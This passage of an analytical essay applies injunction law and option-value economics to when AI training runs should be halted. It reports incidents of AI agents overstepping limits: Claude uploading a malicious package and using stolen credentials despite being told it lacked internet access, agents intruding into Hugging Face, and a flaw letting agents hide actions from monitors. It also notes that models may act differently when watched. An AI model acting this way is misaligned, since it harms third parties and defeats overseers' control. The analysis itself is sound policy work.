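Scholars disagree about which input deserves the most trust. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, would give most weight to the prediction of who will win, since judges are good at evaluating legal arguments and evidence but have trouble quantifying harms. Bray would give that prediction less weight than courts do now, because at an early stage the judge hasn't seen the full record and may not even have identified the central issue, whereas the irreparable harms tend to be close in time and so easier to predict.

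Both arguments have some force for AI. Bray's fits the cost of a short halt, which a developer can estimate from its own plans and accounts, and Lichtman's fits the loss from a breach. People know how to investigate whether a shipment of chips went missing, but it is much harder to estimate how much damage an unreleased model would do.

Bray also worries about lock-in, where a judge who has publicly predicted the outcome may be reluctant to change course. If the officials who order an AI halt also run the investigation, they may likewise be slow to admit that the suspicion was mistaken. In the worked case, doubling the rate of false alarms from 10% to 20% reduces the value of the halt from 71 to 62 and raises the threshold from 4.9% to 7.1%. For judges, Lichtman mentions the remedy of having one decide on the interim order and another, who doesn't know that decision, hear the case. He notes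 that this costs more because two people have to master the same facts. With an AI breach it might also take longer, while the developer loses money.

### Gains from a wrong decision

Posner's formula counts irreparable harms but not irreparable benefits. Lichtman thinks this leaves out half the problem. In his example, a company with a patent on a chemical process asks a court to stop a rival's research. If the court wrongly refuses, the patent holder is harmed, but the rival also gets a benefit it shouldn't have had, and has less reason to look for a method that doesn't infringe. If the court wrongly grants the order, the patent holder gets undeserved protection. Lichtman adds these benefits, $B_D$ for the defendant and $B_P$ for the plaintiff, to the harms:

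$$P\,(H_P + B_D) > (1-P)\,(H_D + B_P)$$

This changes how to treat the 10 that a run earns during the investigation. In the worked case, it is a reason to continue whether or not the run is lawful. Lichtman would treat the 10 earned by a run in breach as part of the error, and so as a reason to halt. With a gain this small, his approach lowers the threshold only from 2% to 1.9%. If continuing earns 60, the threshold falls from 12% to 9.7%.

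His other term may matter more. Suppose a competitor raises the suspicion, and a wrongful halt gives that competitor an undeserved gain of 10. The threshold rises from 1.9% to 20/530, or 3.8%. This is a reason to be more careful with accusations from rivals, even when they are as likely to be true as anyone else's.

Lichtman argues that when a mistake benefits somebody, the private gain isn't necessarily a social one, because the law sets rewards to encourage some behaviour and discourage the rest. His argument depends on the gain being irreversible, and he notes that courts can often take back the profits from unlawful sales. A fine could likewise take back an AI developer's revenue, but it would be much harder to take back what the developer had learned from a forbidden training run.

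### Paying to keep the choice open

"Irreparable" can mean that money can't make up for a loss, or that nobody can reverse it. The second meaning is close to the economists' idea of irreversibility. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle for irreversible harms, under which people pay a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while they learn more. He finds that American environmental statutes implicitly recognize option value. In the worked case, the premium is the 10 lost by halting.

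Brooks goes further and argues that courts should consider irreversibility without weighing harms at all. He imagines a judge who has to decide whether to postpone an execution. She thinks the death penalty is probably constitutional, but there is a 40% chance that further evidence will change her mind. She should obviously postpone it, and in Brooks's view she doesn't need to consider how bad death is. It is enough that an execution fixes everything now, while a postponement leaves almost everything open. His rule is to choose option A over option B if

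$$p\,\Omega_B > (1-p)\,\Omega_A$$

where $p$ is the probability that the court will finally choose A, and $\Omega$ is the share of each option's effects that nobody will be able to reverse by the time of the final decision. For the execution he puts these shares at 5% for postponing and 100% for going ahead, so the rule clearly favours postponing.

In the worked case, continuing makes all of its effects permanent. After a halt, a lawful developer permanently loses 10, about 9% of the 110 it would lose if the run never resumed. The threshold is then 8.3%, so a 10% suspicion still justifies the halt, but by a much smaller margin than with the 2% threshold.

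The thresholds differ because Brooks treats every departure from the law as equally bad. He thinks lawmakers already weighed the harms when they decided what to prohibit, so a judge who weighs them again counts them twice. This is a reasonable worry about courts, whose job is to apply the law, not improve it. It is less convincing for AI red lines, because whoever draws a red line to prevent a catastrophe presumably doesn't think a needless two-week halt is as bad as the catastrophe.

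The difference is larger when both options take effect gradually. The hosted model described earlier does 50 units of damage a month if it is dangerous, and we can assume that taking it offline loses 5 a month. Neither choice locks in more of its effects than the other, so Brooks would have the developer switch the model off only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. Posner's formula puts the threshold at 5/55, or about 9%. Posner's answer seems better here, because the developer could prevent ten times as much damage as it would lose by acting.

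### Does a large enough loss justify any halt?

The threshold $g/L$ falls as the possible loss grows, so a large enough loss has the awkward result of justifying a halt even without an alert. In the example of automated alerts, one breach was among the 910 runs that set off no alert, so a run without an alert still has about a 0.1% chance of being in breach. If a breach loses 500, this chance is far below the 2% threshold, and the developer should not halt the run. If a breach loses 50,000, the threshold is 0.02%, and the developer should halt every run.

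With a loss of a billion, the threshold is one in a hundred million. Hardly anyone could show that the risk from a training run is smaller than that, and a competitor who wanted a halt would only have to describe a large enough disaster. If every suspicion justifies a halt, the threshold no longer helps anyone decide. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money by making a wildly implausible threat with enormous stakes. Some people might still accept halts on such weak suspicions. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends special precautions against worst-case scenarios, on top of the option-based caution about irreversible harms.

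An investigation is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a breach would lose a billion, a lawful run would earn 100, and the chance of a breach is one in a million. The run is worth resuming only if that chance falls below about one in ten million. If an investigation catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of lawful runs, a clean result lowers the chance only to about one in 4.5 million. The developer should therefore abandon the run whatever the investigation finds, so there is no reason to wait for it. The argument for halting on such a faint suspicion is really an argument for banning this run and every other run with the same background risk, and its supporters should defend it as a general prohibition. They may still be right, but their case doesn't depend on a suspicion about one developer.

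Another reply is that huge losses can be on both sides. Suppose a halt itself adds a small probability $q$ of an equally large loss, for example because it delays work that would have prevented a disaster. With a conclusive investigation, halting is then better only if

$$p > \frac{g}{L} + q$$

As $L$ grows, the threshold approaches $q$, not zero. If $q$ is 1%, a suspicion below 1% never justifies a halt, however large the loss. The estimate of $q$ may be as speculative as the estimate of $p$, and this argument won't persuade someone who is confident that $q$ is negligible. But anyone who considers remote catastrophes from continuing should also consider those from halting.

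A decision-maker can also respond to weak suspicions with cheaper measures. Suppose a one-day halt costs 0.5 and allows a quick check that finds half of all breaches and never flags a lawful run as a breach. In the worked case, this halt is worthwhile once the suspicion exceeds 0.5/250, or 0.2%. At a suspicion of 1%, a full halt with a conclusive investigation would lose 5 on average, but the one-day check would gain 2. Bray similarly thinks courts should more often grant time-limited orders and ask the parties to propose milestones that would show whether to extend or end them.

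Finally, the rules can require a minimum of evidence, whatever the stakes. Bray would have judges refuse an interim order unless there is a "serious question" about whether the plaintiff is right, and warns them against trying to prevent every possible harm. Lichtman likewise says preposterous allegations should never lead to an order, because when it is clear who will win, the interim decision should match the final one.

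The case for requiring a minimum level of suspicion is practical, since accusations are easy to make and people can't tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance by thinking about them. The requirement doesn't follow from expected value, because an improbable catastrophe can still have a large expected loss. Its drawback is that officials will sometimes dismiss a faint warning that was true.

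That drawback is smaller if the requirement covers what investigators could check as well as how likely the breach seems. A report that a particular shipment of chips is missing may be improbable, but investigators can look for the chips and revise the probability based on what they find. A general claim that a model might secretly be capable of something terrible may be no less probable, but if no test could confirm it or rule it out, an investigation would be as likely to report a breach when there was none as when there was one. The case for a halt would then have to meet the much higher threshold that applies when nobody expects to learn anything.

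## Which steps in AI development cannot be undone?

The thresholds above assume that once a suspected run continues, nobody can avert the loss of 500. That is true of only some steps in AI development. A developer can delete a model stored on its own machines, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

In between, people can undo part of the damage. Let $r$ be the loss that would remain after the best possible clean-up, including what the clean-up costs. Suppose the run continues while investigators find out the truth, and the developer then abandons it if it is in breach. Compared with halting, continuing gains $g$ and loses an expected $pr$, so halting is better when

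$$p > \frac{g}{r}$$

With $g = 10$, the threshold is 2% if the whole 500 would remain, 10% if 100 would remain, and 20% if only 50 would. At a 10% suspicion, then, a halt is worthwhile only if more than a fifth of the loss would be permanent. (This assumes that investigators learn as much while the run continues as they would during a halt.)

### Impossible to undo, or only expensive

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) suggests that reversibility is a continuum, measured by the cost of restoring what was there before. No amount of money can bring back people killed by air pollution.

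Sunstein argues that irreversible losses matter both because of option value and because some losses have no substitute. Neither money nor another species can replace an extinct species. He adds that this doesn't make a species infinitely valuable, since people still decide how much to give up to save it.

AI can cause losses that are costly to reverse and losses that are strictly irreversible. A company can replace a damaged server, but someone whose medical records a stranger has read can't make the stranger forget them.

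In the formula, a clean-up bill of 400 adds as much to $r$ as a permanent loss of 400. But a clean-up bill is easier to estimate, and a court can make the developer pay it. Payment only helps, though, if somebody can still do the cleaning up.

### Steps the developer still controls

A developer can undo most of a training run by stopping it and deleting the results. The money and computer time are lost, and the staff remember what they learned, but nobody outside the organization has been harmed.

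Undoing a training run may be harder in practice than in principle. Sunstein discusses a 1989 case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that officials are less likely to tear down a project once it is built. A developer with a model that is 95% trained may be just as reluctant to delete it. Some training also lets the model use tools and reach other computers, and stopping the run doesn't undo what the model did there.

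A **checkpoint** is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. A developer who knows where all the copies are can easily delete it, but the deletion is hard to reverse because the developer would have to repeat the training. Investigators would also lose the model they wanted to examine. An interim halt should therefore preserve checkpoints and leave their destruction to a final ban.

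**Internal use with tools** is harder to undo. If employees let a model write code or manage accounts on the company's systems, they have to know everything it did before they can reverse it. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A developer with gaps in its records may have to rebuild every system that an agent could have changed, which is expensive but usually possible.

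When a developer offers **access through an interface**, it runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June. Users keep the answers they have already received, which may include working code or text they can use to train another model. The loss that a shutdown cannot reverse therefore grows with the number of users and how long they have access.

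After **mass adoption**, the developer can still switch the model off, but people have come to rely on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that if a new technology turns out to be harmful, each sector that has adopted it has some chance of being unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, where it may be impossible to stop the use of language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

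Schools taught without language models until recently and could in principle do so again, but pupils can use the models at home and teachers may have reorganised their courses around them. No single developer could reverse this adoption, because pupils could switch to a competitor's product. Reversal probably gets harder with every year of use, so a short halt matters more before adoption than after it.

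### Steps that put copies out of reach

**Publishing a model's weights** is the clearest case of a strictly irreversible step. The developer can take down the download page, but everyone who downloaded the model can still run it offline, modify it and pass it on. Undoing the release would require finding and deleting every copy.

In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models, which run on their providers' servers, to analyse an intrusion into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's staff then used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines. The lack of outside control helped the defenders in this case, but it would also help an attacker with a copy of the weights.

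Copies of published weights remain, but the harm from them may shrink as defenders prepare for what the model can do. A dangerous model may also matter less once people can protect themselves against stronger ones. This is a reason to delay publication until defences are ready, but not necessarily to forbid it.

**Theft or escape of weights** is similar, except that there may be only a few copies at first. A thief may copy the weights, or a model may copy itself to a computer that its developer doesn't control. Police might recover a copy, but they could hardly prove that no others exist, and the developer may not even know of the theft. Anthropic said that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents the company found in July, so they were not escapes in this sense.

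**Publishing a dangerous method** is even harder to reverse than publishing weights, because a method may fit on a few pages and readers can remember it. Whether the danger lasts depends on whether there is a fix. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and that its developers released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw. The flaw will stay public, but it is of little use against anyone who has installed the update. There is no comparable update to protect people from a published recipe for a biological weapon. Where a fix is possible, developers can delay publishing until it is available.

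### An agent's acts on outside systems

Some of the harm AI agents did in 2026 lasted long after they had stopped. To recover from the July intrusion, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Most of this damage could be reversed with effort. But the agents had also gained access to some internal datasets, and replacing credentials doesn't undo any copying of that data.

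A brief incident can do lasting damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, told that it had no internet access, uploaded a malicious software package to a real public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. It had also stolen credentials from a security company, and Claude used them to get further into that company's systems. Removing the package prevented new infections but did not return the stolen credentials.

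Harm that nobody has noticed is especially likely to last. For example, an organisation won't know to change stolen credentials until it learns of the theft. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April, but Anthropic discovered all three only in late July. Two of the three affected organisations had not detected anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

OpenAI has had to search for such cases on a much larger scale. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) and expected the review to take months.

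A notification doesn't necessarily mean a break-in, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident the most severe it had found so far. Fortune (2026) describes incidents of varying severity. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, but someone can presumably reverse them in a few minutes. Agents also left one user's access key in a public log. The owner can replace the key but may never find out who used it before then.

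Even acts that seem final differ in how far they can be undone. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) lists a judge publishing a sentence and a trader executing a trade as digital acts whose consequences people can't undo. But appeal courts can overturn sentences, and a trader can often sell what they bought by mistake, perhaps at a loss. When an agent acts on someone else's system, how reversible the act is depends on how much the other party can recover and how soon they find out.

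### If everything is irreversible

One objection is that all acts are irreversible in some sense, and large changes tend to be harder to reverse than small ones. If so, the case for interim halts amounts to a general rule of delaying large changes to preserve option value. That rule would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution and much social and material progress since.

The first part of this is right. Sunstein points out that time runs only one way, so someone who plays tennis instead of working loses that afternoon for good, and a five-year delay in drilling for oil is also an irreversible loss. But irreversibility in this sense gives no reason to prefer halting to continuing, because both use up time. The calculation already includes the time lost in a halt, as the 10 the run would have earned.

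An irreversible loss justifies a halt only if it is also serious. In Sunstein's example, losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but that is no reason to take special precautions against it. The earlier conditions also apply, so a halt must be able to change the decision, and its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks.

The industrial revolution does not meet these conditions. No test lasting a few weeks could have shown in 1780 whether factories would be good for humanity, and people learned about factories mostly by building and working in them. A delay long enough to be useful would also have meant giving up a great deal. A two-week wait before a developer publishes one suspect model differs in all these respects.

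A general preference for delaying large changes would not single out the steps that cannot be undone. A training run can occupy a data centre for months and leave behind only files that its developer can delete. Uploading those files for anyone to download takes very little effort, but the developer cannot delete the copies other people make. The preference would stop the training and might overlook the upload.

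The objection does work against the broader claim that everyone should slow AI down because it will change society irreversibly. That claim doesn't identify a step to stop or an investigation that will end, and the losses from a general slowdown could be very large. It may still be correct, but its supporters have to explain what people would learn in the extra years and how they would use that knowledge.

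### Halting only the irreversible steps

According to Bray, an interim court order can protect the remedies available to the court at the end of the case, preview the final decision, or speed it up. A narrow AI halt would mainly protect remedies. If a developer postpones publishing a model, a regulator that later finds a breach can still order the model deleted, but after publication such an order would be useless.

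The table pairs each step with a restriction that would keep the choice open during an investigation.

| Step | Can anyone undo it? | Narrow restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Training without outside access | Almost entirely | Often none |
| Keeping a checkpoint | Yes, by deleting it | No deleting or copying |
| Internal use with tools | Mostly, if the records are complete | Remove access to sensitive systems |
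| Access through an interface | Future use, but not past answers | Suspend the risky feature, or all access |
| Mass adoption | At a cost that grows with time | Limit users or keep the model out of the riskiest uses |
| Publishing weights | No | Postpone publication |
| Theft or escape of weights | Hardly ever | Isolate the weights and tighten security |
| An agent's acts on outside systems | Partly | Cut off internet access |
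| Publishing a dangerous method | No, but a fix may remove the danger | Wait for the fix |

A narrow halt can be better than a full one because each restriction has to justify its own cost. In the worked case, suppose that 450 of the possible loss of 500 would come from publishing the model or letting it act on outside systems, and 50 from the training itself. Suppose also that freezing release and outside access costs 2, and stopping the training as well costs another 8. The freeze is then worthwhile at any suspicion above 2/450, or about 0.4%, but stopping the training too is worthwhile only above 8/50, or 16%. At a 10% suspicion, the freeze is better than continuing by 43, and a full halt is better by 40.

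That small advantage depends on the freeze working. If there is more than about a 7% chance that the model will reach the outside world anyway and cause the loss of 450, the full halt is better. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed, which shows that even rare failures happen over that many runs. It had also thought the environments had no internet access. A developer that has just discovered such a failure has little reason to trust its other barriers until it has tested them.

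A sensible sequence is to stop broadly at first, test the barriers, then restart the work that can safely continue. OpenAI did roughly this in September 2026 and barred internet access when it resumed training on 1 October.

Breyer's point about finished projects is the main reason to stop training for longer, because the nearer a model is to completion, the less likely its developer is to abandon it if investigators find a breach. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to agree in advance to delete the model if a breach is found, or by putting the checkpoints under someone else's control.

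The same reasoning applies to products already in use. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it may help to forbid a new technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough to justify wider use. A developer that suspects an AI breach might keep a model available for translation or tutoring while suspending its ability to control other software. This makes sense only if the suspected breach involves that ability. If investigators suspect that outsiders are stealing the weights, the developer has to secure the machines that hold them, and removing a feature for ordinary users won't help.

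## Will a halt produce the evidence it waits for?

A halt can stop the right activity and still be a waste if nobody learns anything from it. In the worked case, continuing is worth 50, while a halt is worth 90 if the investigation settles the question and 40 if it reveals nothing. The decision therefore depends on what the investigation can reveal, since switching off a machine doesn't produce evidence by itself.

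Arrow and Fisher's planner gets the evidence whether or not anyone develops the land. The same may be true for people investigating a suspected AI breach if existing records contain the answer. But they may have to keep the AI running to find out, as an oil company has to drill to learn how much oil is under the seabed.

### When only the activity is informative

Two articles published in 1984, Freeman's *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* and one by J. R. Miller and F. Lad, examine cases where people can get the information only by developing some of the land. In those cases, learning is a reason to go ahead.

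The worked case shows how this can reverse the argument. Suppose a halted run would reveal nothing, but a continuing run would show whether it was in breach in time to avert half of the loss. Halting is worth 40. Continuing is worth $10 + 90 - 25 = 75$, compared with 50 if nobody learns anything. The prospect of evidence therefore adds 25 to the value of continuing and strengthens the case against the halt.

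Freeman also claimed that quasi-option value could be negative even if the planner learns without developing. Fisher and Hanemann answered both points in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985). They thought Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of halting. Only the net benefit can be negative. In the variant of the worked case where the gain from running on is 60, the net benefit of halting is −10, but the quasi-option value is still 50.

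Fisher and Hanemann explain quasi-option value as a tax that would correct a planner who ignores learning. In the original worked case, such a planner values continuing at 50 and halting at 40, and so continues. A tax of 50 on continuing reduces its value to 0. The planner then prefers halting by 40, the same margin as a planner who took the investigation into account from the start.

They conceded the other point at once. If only development yields the information, it "surely requires no algebra" to see that the case for some development is stronger. They called this dependent learning, because the evidence depends on the activity, and called Arrow and Fisher's case independent learning. (Independent learning can still take money and effort. It only means that the information comes from research, or from the passage of time, and not from the development.)

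How much the concession matters depends on whether development is the only source of information. It may be for an oil field off the California coast, where the uncertainty is about the benefits of development and a company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether the field is worth exploiting. Fisher and Hanemann argued that in most disputes over wild land, the uncertainty is about the environmental costs or the benefits of preservation, which people can research without developing anything.

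It also matters how much development people need in order to learn. Freeman assumed that any amount of development reveals everything. If so, a planner can develop one hectare in a thousand and keep the choice open for the other 999. This supports a small trial, but it leaves the choice between waiting and developing the whole tract almost unchanged. If information comes in more gradually, the best amount to develop may be somewhere in between. In the version published in 1987, Fisher and Hanemann called the positive sign of quasi-option value "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

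Stopping can also add to the evidence. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accepted that exploratory drilling undermines the usual result, but noted that people often learn more by conserving a resource. The same can be true of AI. A training run changes the model at every step, so the version that set off an alert may soon be gone unless somebody has saved it. An agent with access to its own records could also alter them while investigators are reading them.

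### Models of learning about AI

The same disagreement appears in economic models of how fast society should adopt AI. These models cover whole economies over years or decades, so their numbers are of little use for judging a two-week halt, but their assumptions about learning matter a great deal.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning comes with time alone. AI may or may not be heading for a disaster, in which it turns out to have many harmful uses, and if it is, the disaster arrives at a constant average rate $\lambda$. Every quiet year then makes a disaster less likely. If the initial probability is $\mu_0$, the probability after $t$ years without a disaster is

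$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \mu_0}$$

In their numerical example, the initial probability that AI is harmful is 20%. If it is, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using AI at that point could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that AI is harmful falls to about 8%. The best policy is to adopt AI in a few sectors first and speed up only when people are fairly confident that it is safe. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI improves at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when AI improves faster because a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful.

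On these figures, one quiet month lowers the probability from 20% to 19.9%. An interim halt that relied on this kind of learning would be pointless. Investigators need evidence that is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and a few weeks without a disaster is likely under both.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that the danger becomes apparent at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. In their model, years without trouble are therefore evidence about the danger even if nobody has adopted the technology. But for a single halted run, the lack of trouble is no evidence about whether the model was in breach, because a stopped model does nothing in either case. They acknowledge that early adoption may in practice increase the risk or help people learn, and suggest that society might try the technology in a few sectors first.

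Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so with no adoption the planner learns nothing.

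Suppose that each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1, that it also does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. A planner who can't learn should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now let adoption be both informative and reversible, with a 30% probability of harm. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. It also reveals the truth, so the planner continues only in the 70% of cases where AI is harmless, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. Adoption is now worthwhile at any probability of harm below about 39%. (Gans's draft of January 2024 prints formulas that don't quite follow from its own equations for expected value. The figures here come from the equations.)

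If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn by doing moves a planner away from adopting AI everywhere or nowhere. At a 20% probability of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt AI throughout the economy, but one who can should adopt it in about 69% of the economy, so that the rest can stay out if it proves harmful. At 27%, a planner who couldn't learn wouldn't adopt AI at all, but one who can should adopt it in about 45% of the economy to find out more. The table gives Gans's general results, where an optimistic planner is one who would adopt AI even without the chance to learn.

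| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Only the bottom right cell matches the situation that Arrow and Fisher studied. The usual argument for halts therefore holds only if the step is irreversible and people can learn without taking it.

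Gans thinks people can't learn about many of the harms of AI in a lab. A lab test can find direct effects, but it will often miss the effects of people changing their behaviour in response. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first but change how people behave once it is widely used. Lab tests are more reliable for things that work the same way outside the lab, such as drugs or building materials. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his study, the reason to pause has to be what people can find out about such harms before the pause ends.

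This is a strong argument against pausing AI over possible disruption to schools or employment, but a weaker one against an interim halt over a red line. Gans's planner can learn a little by allowing a little adoption, because the harm grows in proportion to the scale. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model has no such option, since one upload may be enough to cause the whole loss. And whether a developer secretly trained a model above an agreed size has nothing to do with how the public responds to the model.

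Sergio Rebelo, João Guerreiro and Pedro Teles studied a case between the two kinds of learning in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). As Gans describes their model, developers run a "beta test" that produces evidence about harm before anyone adopts the product, and the model compares what testing is worth to the developer with what it is worth to society. Testing has downsides, but the tester can limit them by exposing very little of the economy. Gans therefore groups it with lab learning, while others class it as learning by doing. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a beta test involves running the system, but only on a small scale. An investigator who tests a copy of a halted model does much the same thing.

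### A limit on the pace

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up or by letting time pass at its present scale. A larger scale brings more benefit if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad, and nobody can reduce the scale afterwards. A firm chooses how fast to expand and takes more risk than society would like, because it bears only part of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. A regulator knows at most as much as the firm and doesn't know how the firm learns.

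The regulator can tax the firm, limit it, or do both. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. The firm can choose any scale below the cap.

The main theorem is that no rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the firm's preferences and however it learns. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than direct control. The speed limit always does at least as well as direct control. If the firm expands right up to the cap, society gets what direct control would have given it. If the firm stays below the cap, it has probably seen bad news. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, news that makes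 the firm hold back is also a good reason for society to want less expansion.

A second theorem shows that, if there are finitely many levels of scale, the speed limit is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never want to rewrite. Other rules can give the same guarantee by combining the cap with payments, but at some point the regulator would have reason to replace them. This result is useful for halts because a developer may otherwise gamble that the regulator will give in.

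In the model, the cap on a technology's scale stops rising when the evidence turns bad, but the technology stays in use at its present level and people continue to learn from that use. A halt that switches an AI model off ends both the use and the learning that comes from it. So the theorem supports a freeze on expansion more directly than a shutdown. It also leaves the level of the cap to the regulator's judgement, and Koh and Sanguanmoo say that who should set and enforce such limits is still an open question.

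The model allows for evidence that takes both time and scale to gather. A side effect may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for years. Neither a long wait at small scale nor a short trial at large scale would find it, and no interim halt could either.

With hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was premature. Their reasons are that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that people had learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion somewhat weakens the claim about harm, but in a way it supports the claim about learning, since people learned about this behaviour from running the agents. A judgement about an industry-wide pause doesn't settle whether to halt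 one developer on a specific suspicion.

Waiting can also be worthwhile for a reason other than learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that it gives people time to make a technology safer, and that their results still hold when a bad technology can become a good one. In the worked case, suppose the developer uses the halt to install a general safeguard that would make 30% of breaching runs harmless, without ever finding out whether this run was one of them. Repaired runs gain 100 like lawful ones, so the halt is worth

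$$90 + 0.1 \times (0.3 \times 100 - 0.7 \times 500) = 58$$

This is more than the 50 from continuing. For the safeguard alone to justify the halt, it has to work in more than a sixth of breaches. A developer that wants to halt for this reason should be able to say what it will repair.

### Halting or running on under watch

So far the developer has had to choose between stopping the run and letting it continue unobserved. It can also let the run continue under watch, with investigators ready to stop it as soon as they find a breach. Let $s$ be the share of the loss that a run in breach causes before they stop it. If the investigators always find the truth, running on under watch is worth

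$$10 + 0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times s \times 500 = 100 - 50s$$

A halt that reveals everything is worth 90, so watching is better if $s$, the share of a breach's damage done before the stop, is below 0.2. Watching is worth 95 if that share is a tenth and 75 if it is half. A halt that reveals nothing is worth 40, which is less than watching at any value of $s$, because watching is worth 50 even at $s = 1$.

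The break-even share falls as suspicion rises. It is 0.2 at 10% suspicion, 0.1 at 20%, and 0.05 at 40%. At 2%, the suspicion threshold for a conclusive investigation, watching is better unless the whole loss would happen before the stop.

If a breach would do its damage evenly over thirty days, investigators have six days to catch it before a halt would have been better. Other losses happen all at once, as when somebody publishes a model's weights. Then $s$ is the chance that the event happens before anyone intervenes, and a developer that relies on monitoring needs to be at least 80% sure of stopping it in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts allows a very short period of monitored operation, which seems sensible where little can go wrong in half an hour. An agent with internet access, however, can do a lot in that time.

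The calculation also assumes that investigators learn equally much either way. Let $h$ be the share of breaches they would detect during a halt, and $w$ the share they would detect in a watched run. To keep things simple, assume they never incriminate a lawful run. At a 10% suspicion, watching is better when

$$s < \frac{0.2 - (h - w)}{w}$$

The 0.2 is the gain from running on divided by the expected loss, or 10/50. The table gives some examples.

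| Breaches detected in a halt | Breaches detected under watch | Watching is better if the share of loss before the stop is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | below 20% |
| 80% | 80% | below 25% |
| 50% | 100% | below 70% |
| 100% | 90% | below 11% |
| 100% | 80% | never |

The third row describes the oil company's situation, where the activity itself is the best source of evidence. The last row shows how much a developer loses with poor monitoring. If monitoring misses one in five of the breaches a halt would have caught, the halt is at least as good, even if investigators stop every detected breach instantly.

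Poor monitoring is a realistic worry. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Nobody was looking for it, so it isn't a fair test of monitoring, but it shows that a model can break into another organisation's systems without setting off an alarm that anyone acts on. A capable model may also behave differently if it can tell someone is watching.

The developer's own preference isn't a reliable guide to whether to halt. If it would bear only a fifth of the loss, or 100 out of 500, watching is worth $100 - 10s$ to the developer, which is more than the 90 from halting unless the entire loss happens before the stop. It would therefore choose to watch even when half of the damage would be done first, although the halt is better for society by 15. Koh and Sanguanmoo have this kind of firm in mind, and the difference between its interest and society's is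 a reason for someone else to decide, or at least to set the conditions for running on.

The OECD chapter notes that in climate policy, damage can mount while people wait to learn more. Choosing to watch a suspected breach likewise means accepting the damage done before the investigators finish.

Developers also have options between a full halt and full deployment. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, study an investor who learns faster the more money is in a project but can't take any out. Under certain conditions, the best plan is to invest a little and add more only when confidence in the project reaches a new high. A developer that needs evidence from live use could similarly restart at a small scale and expand as results come in.

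### Which evidence survives a stop

Whether investigators learn anything from a halt depends on what they need to find out. Most of the evidence about what somebody did already exists. It doesn't disappear when the activity stops, and may be safer afterwards. But evidence about how a system would behave among real users may not exist yet.

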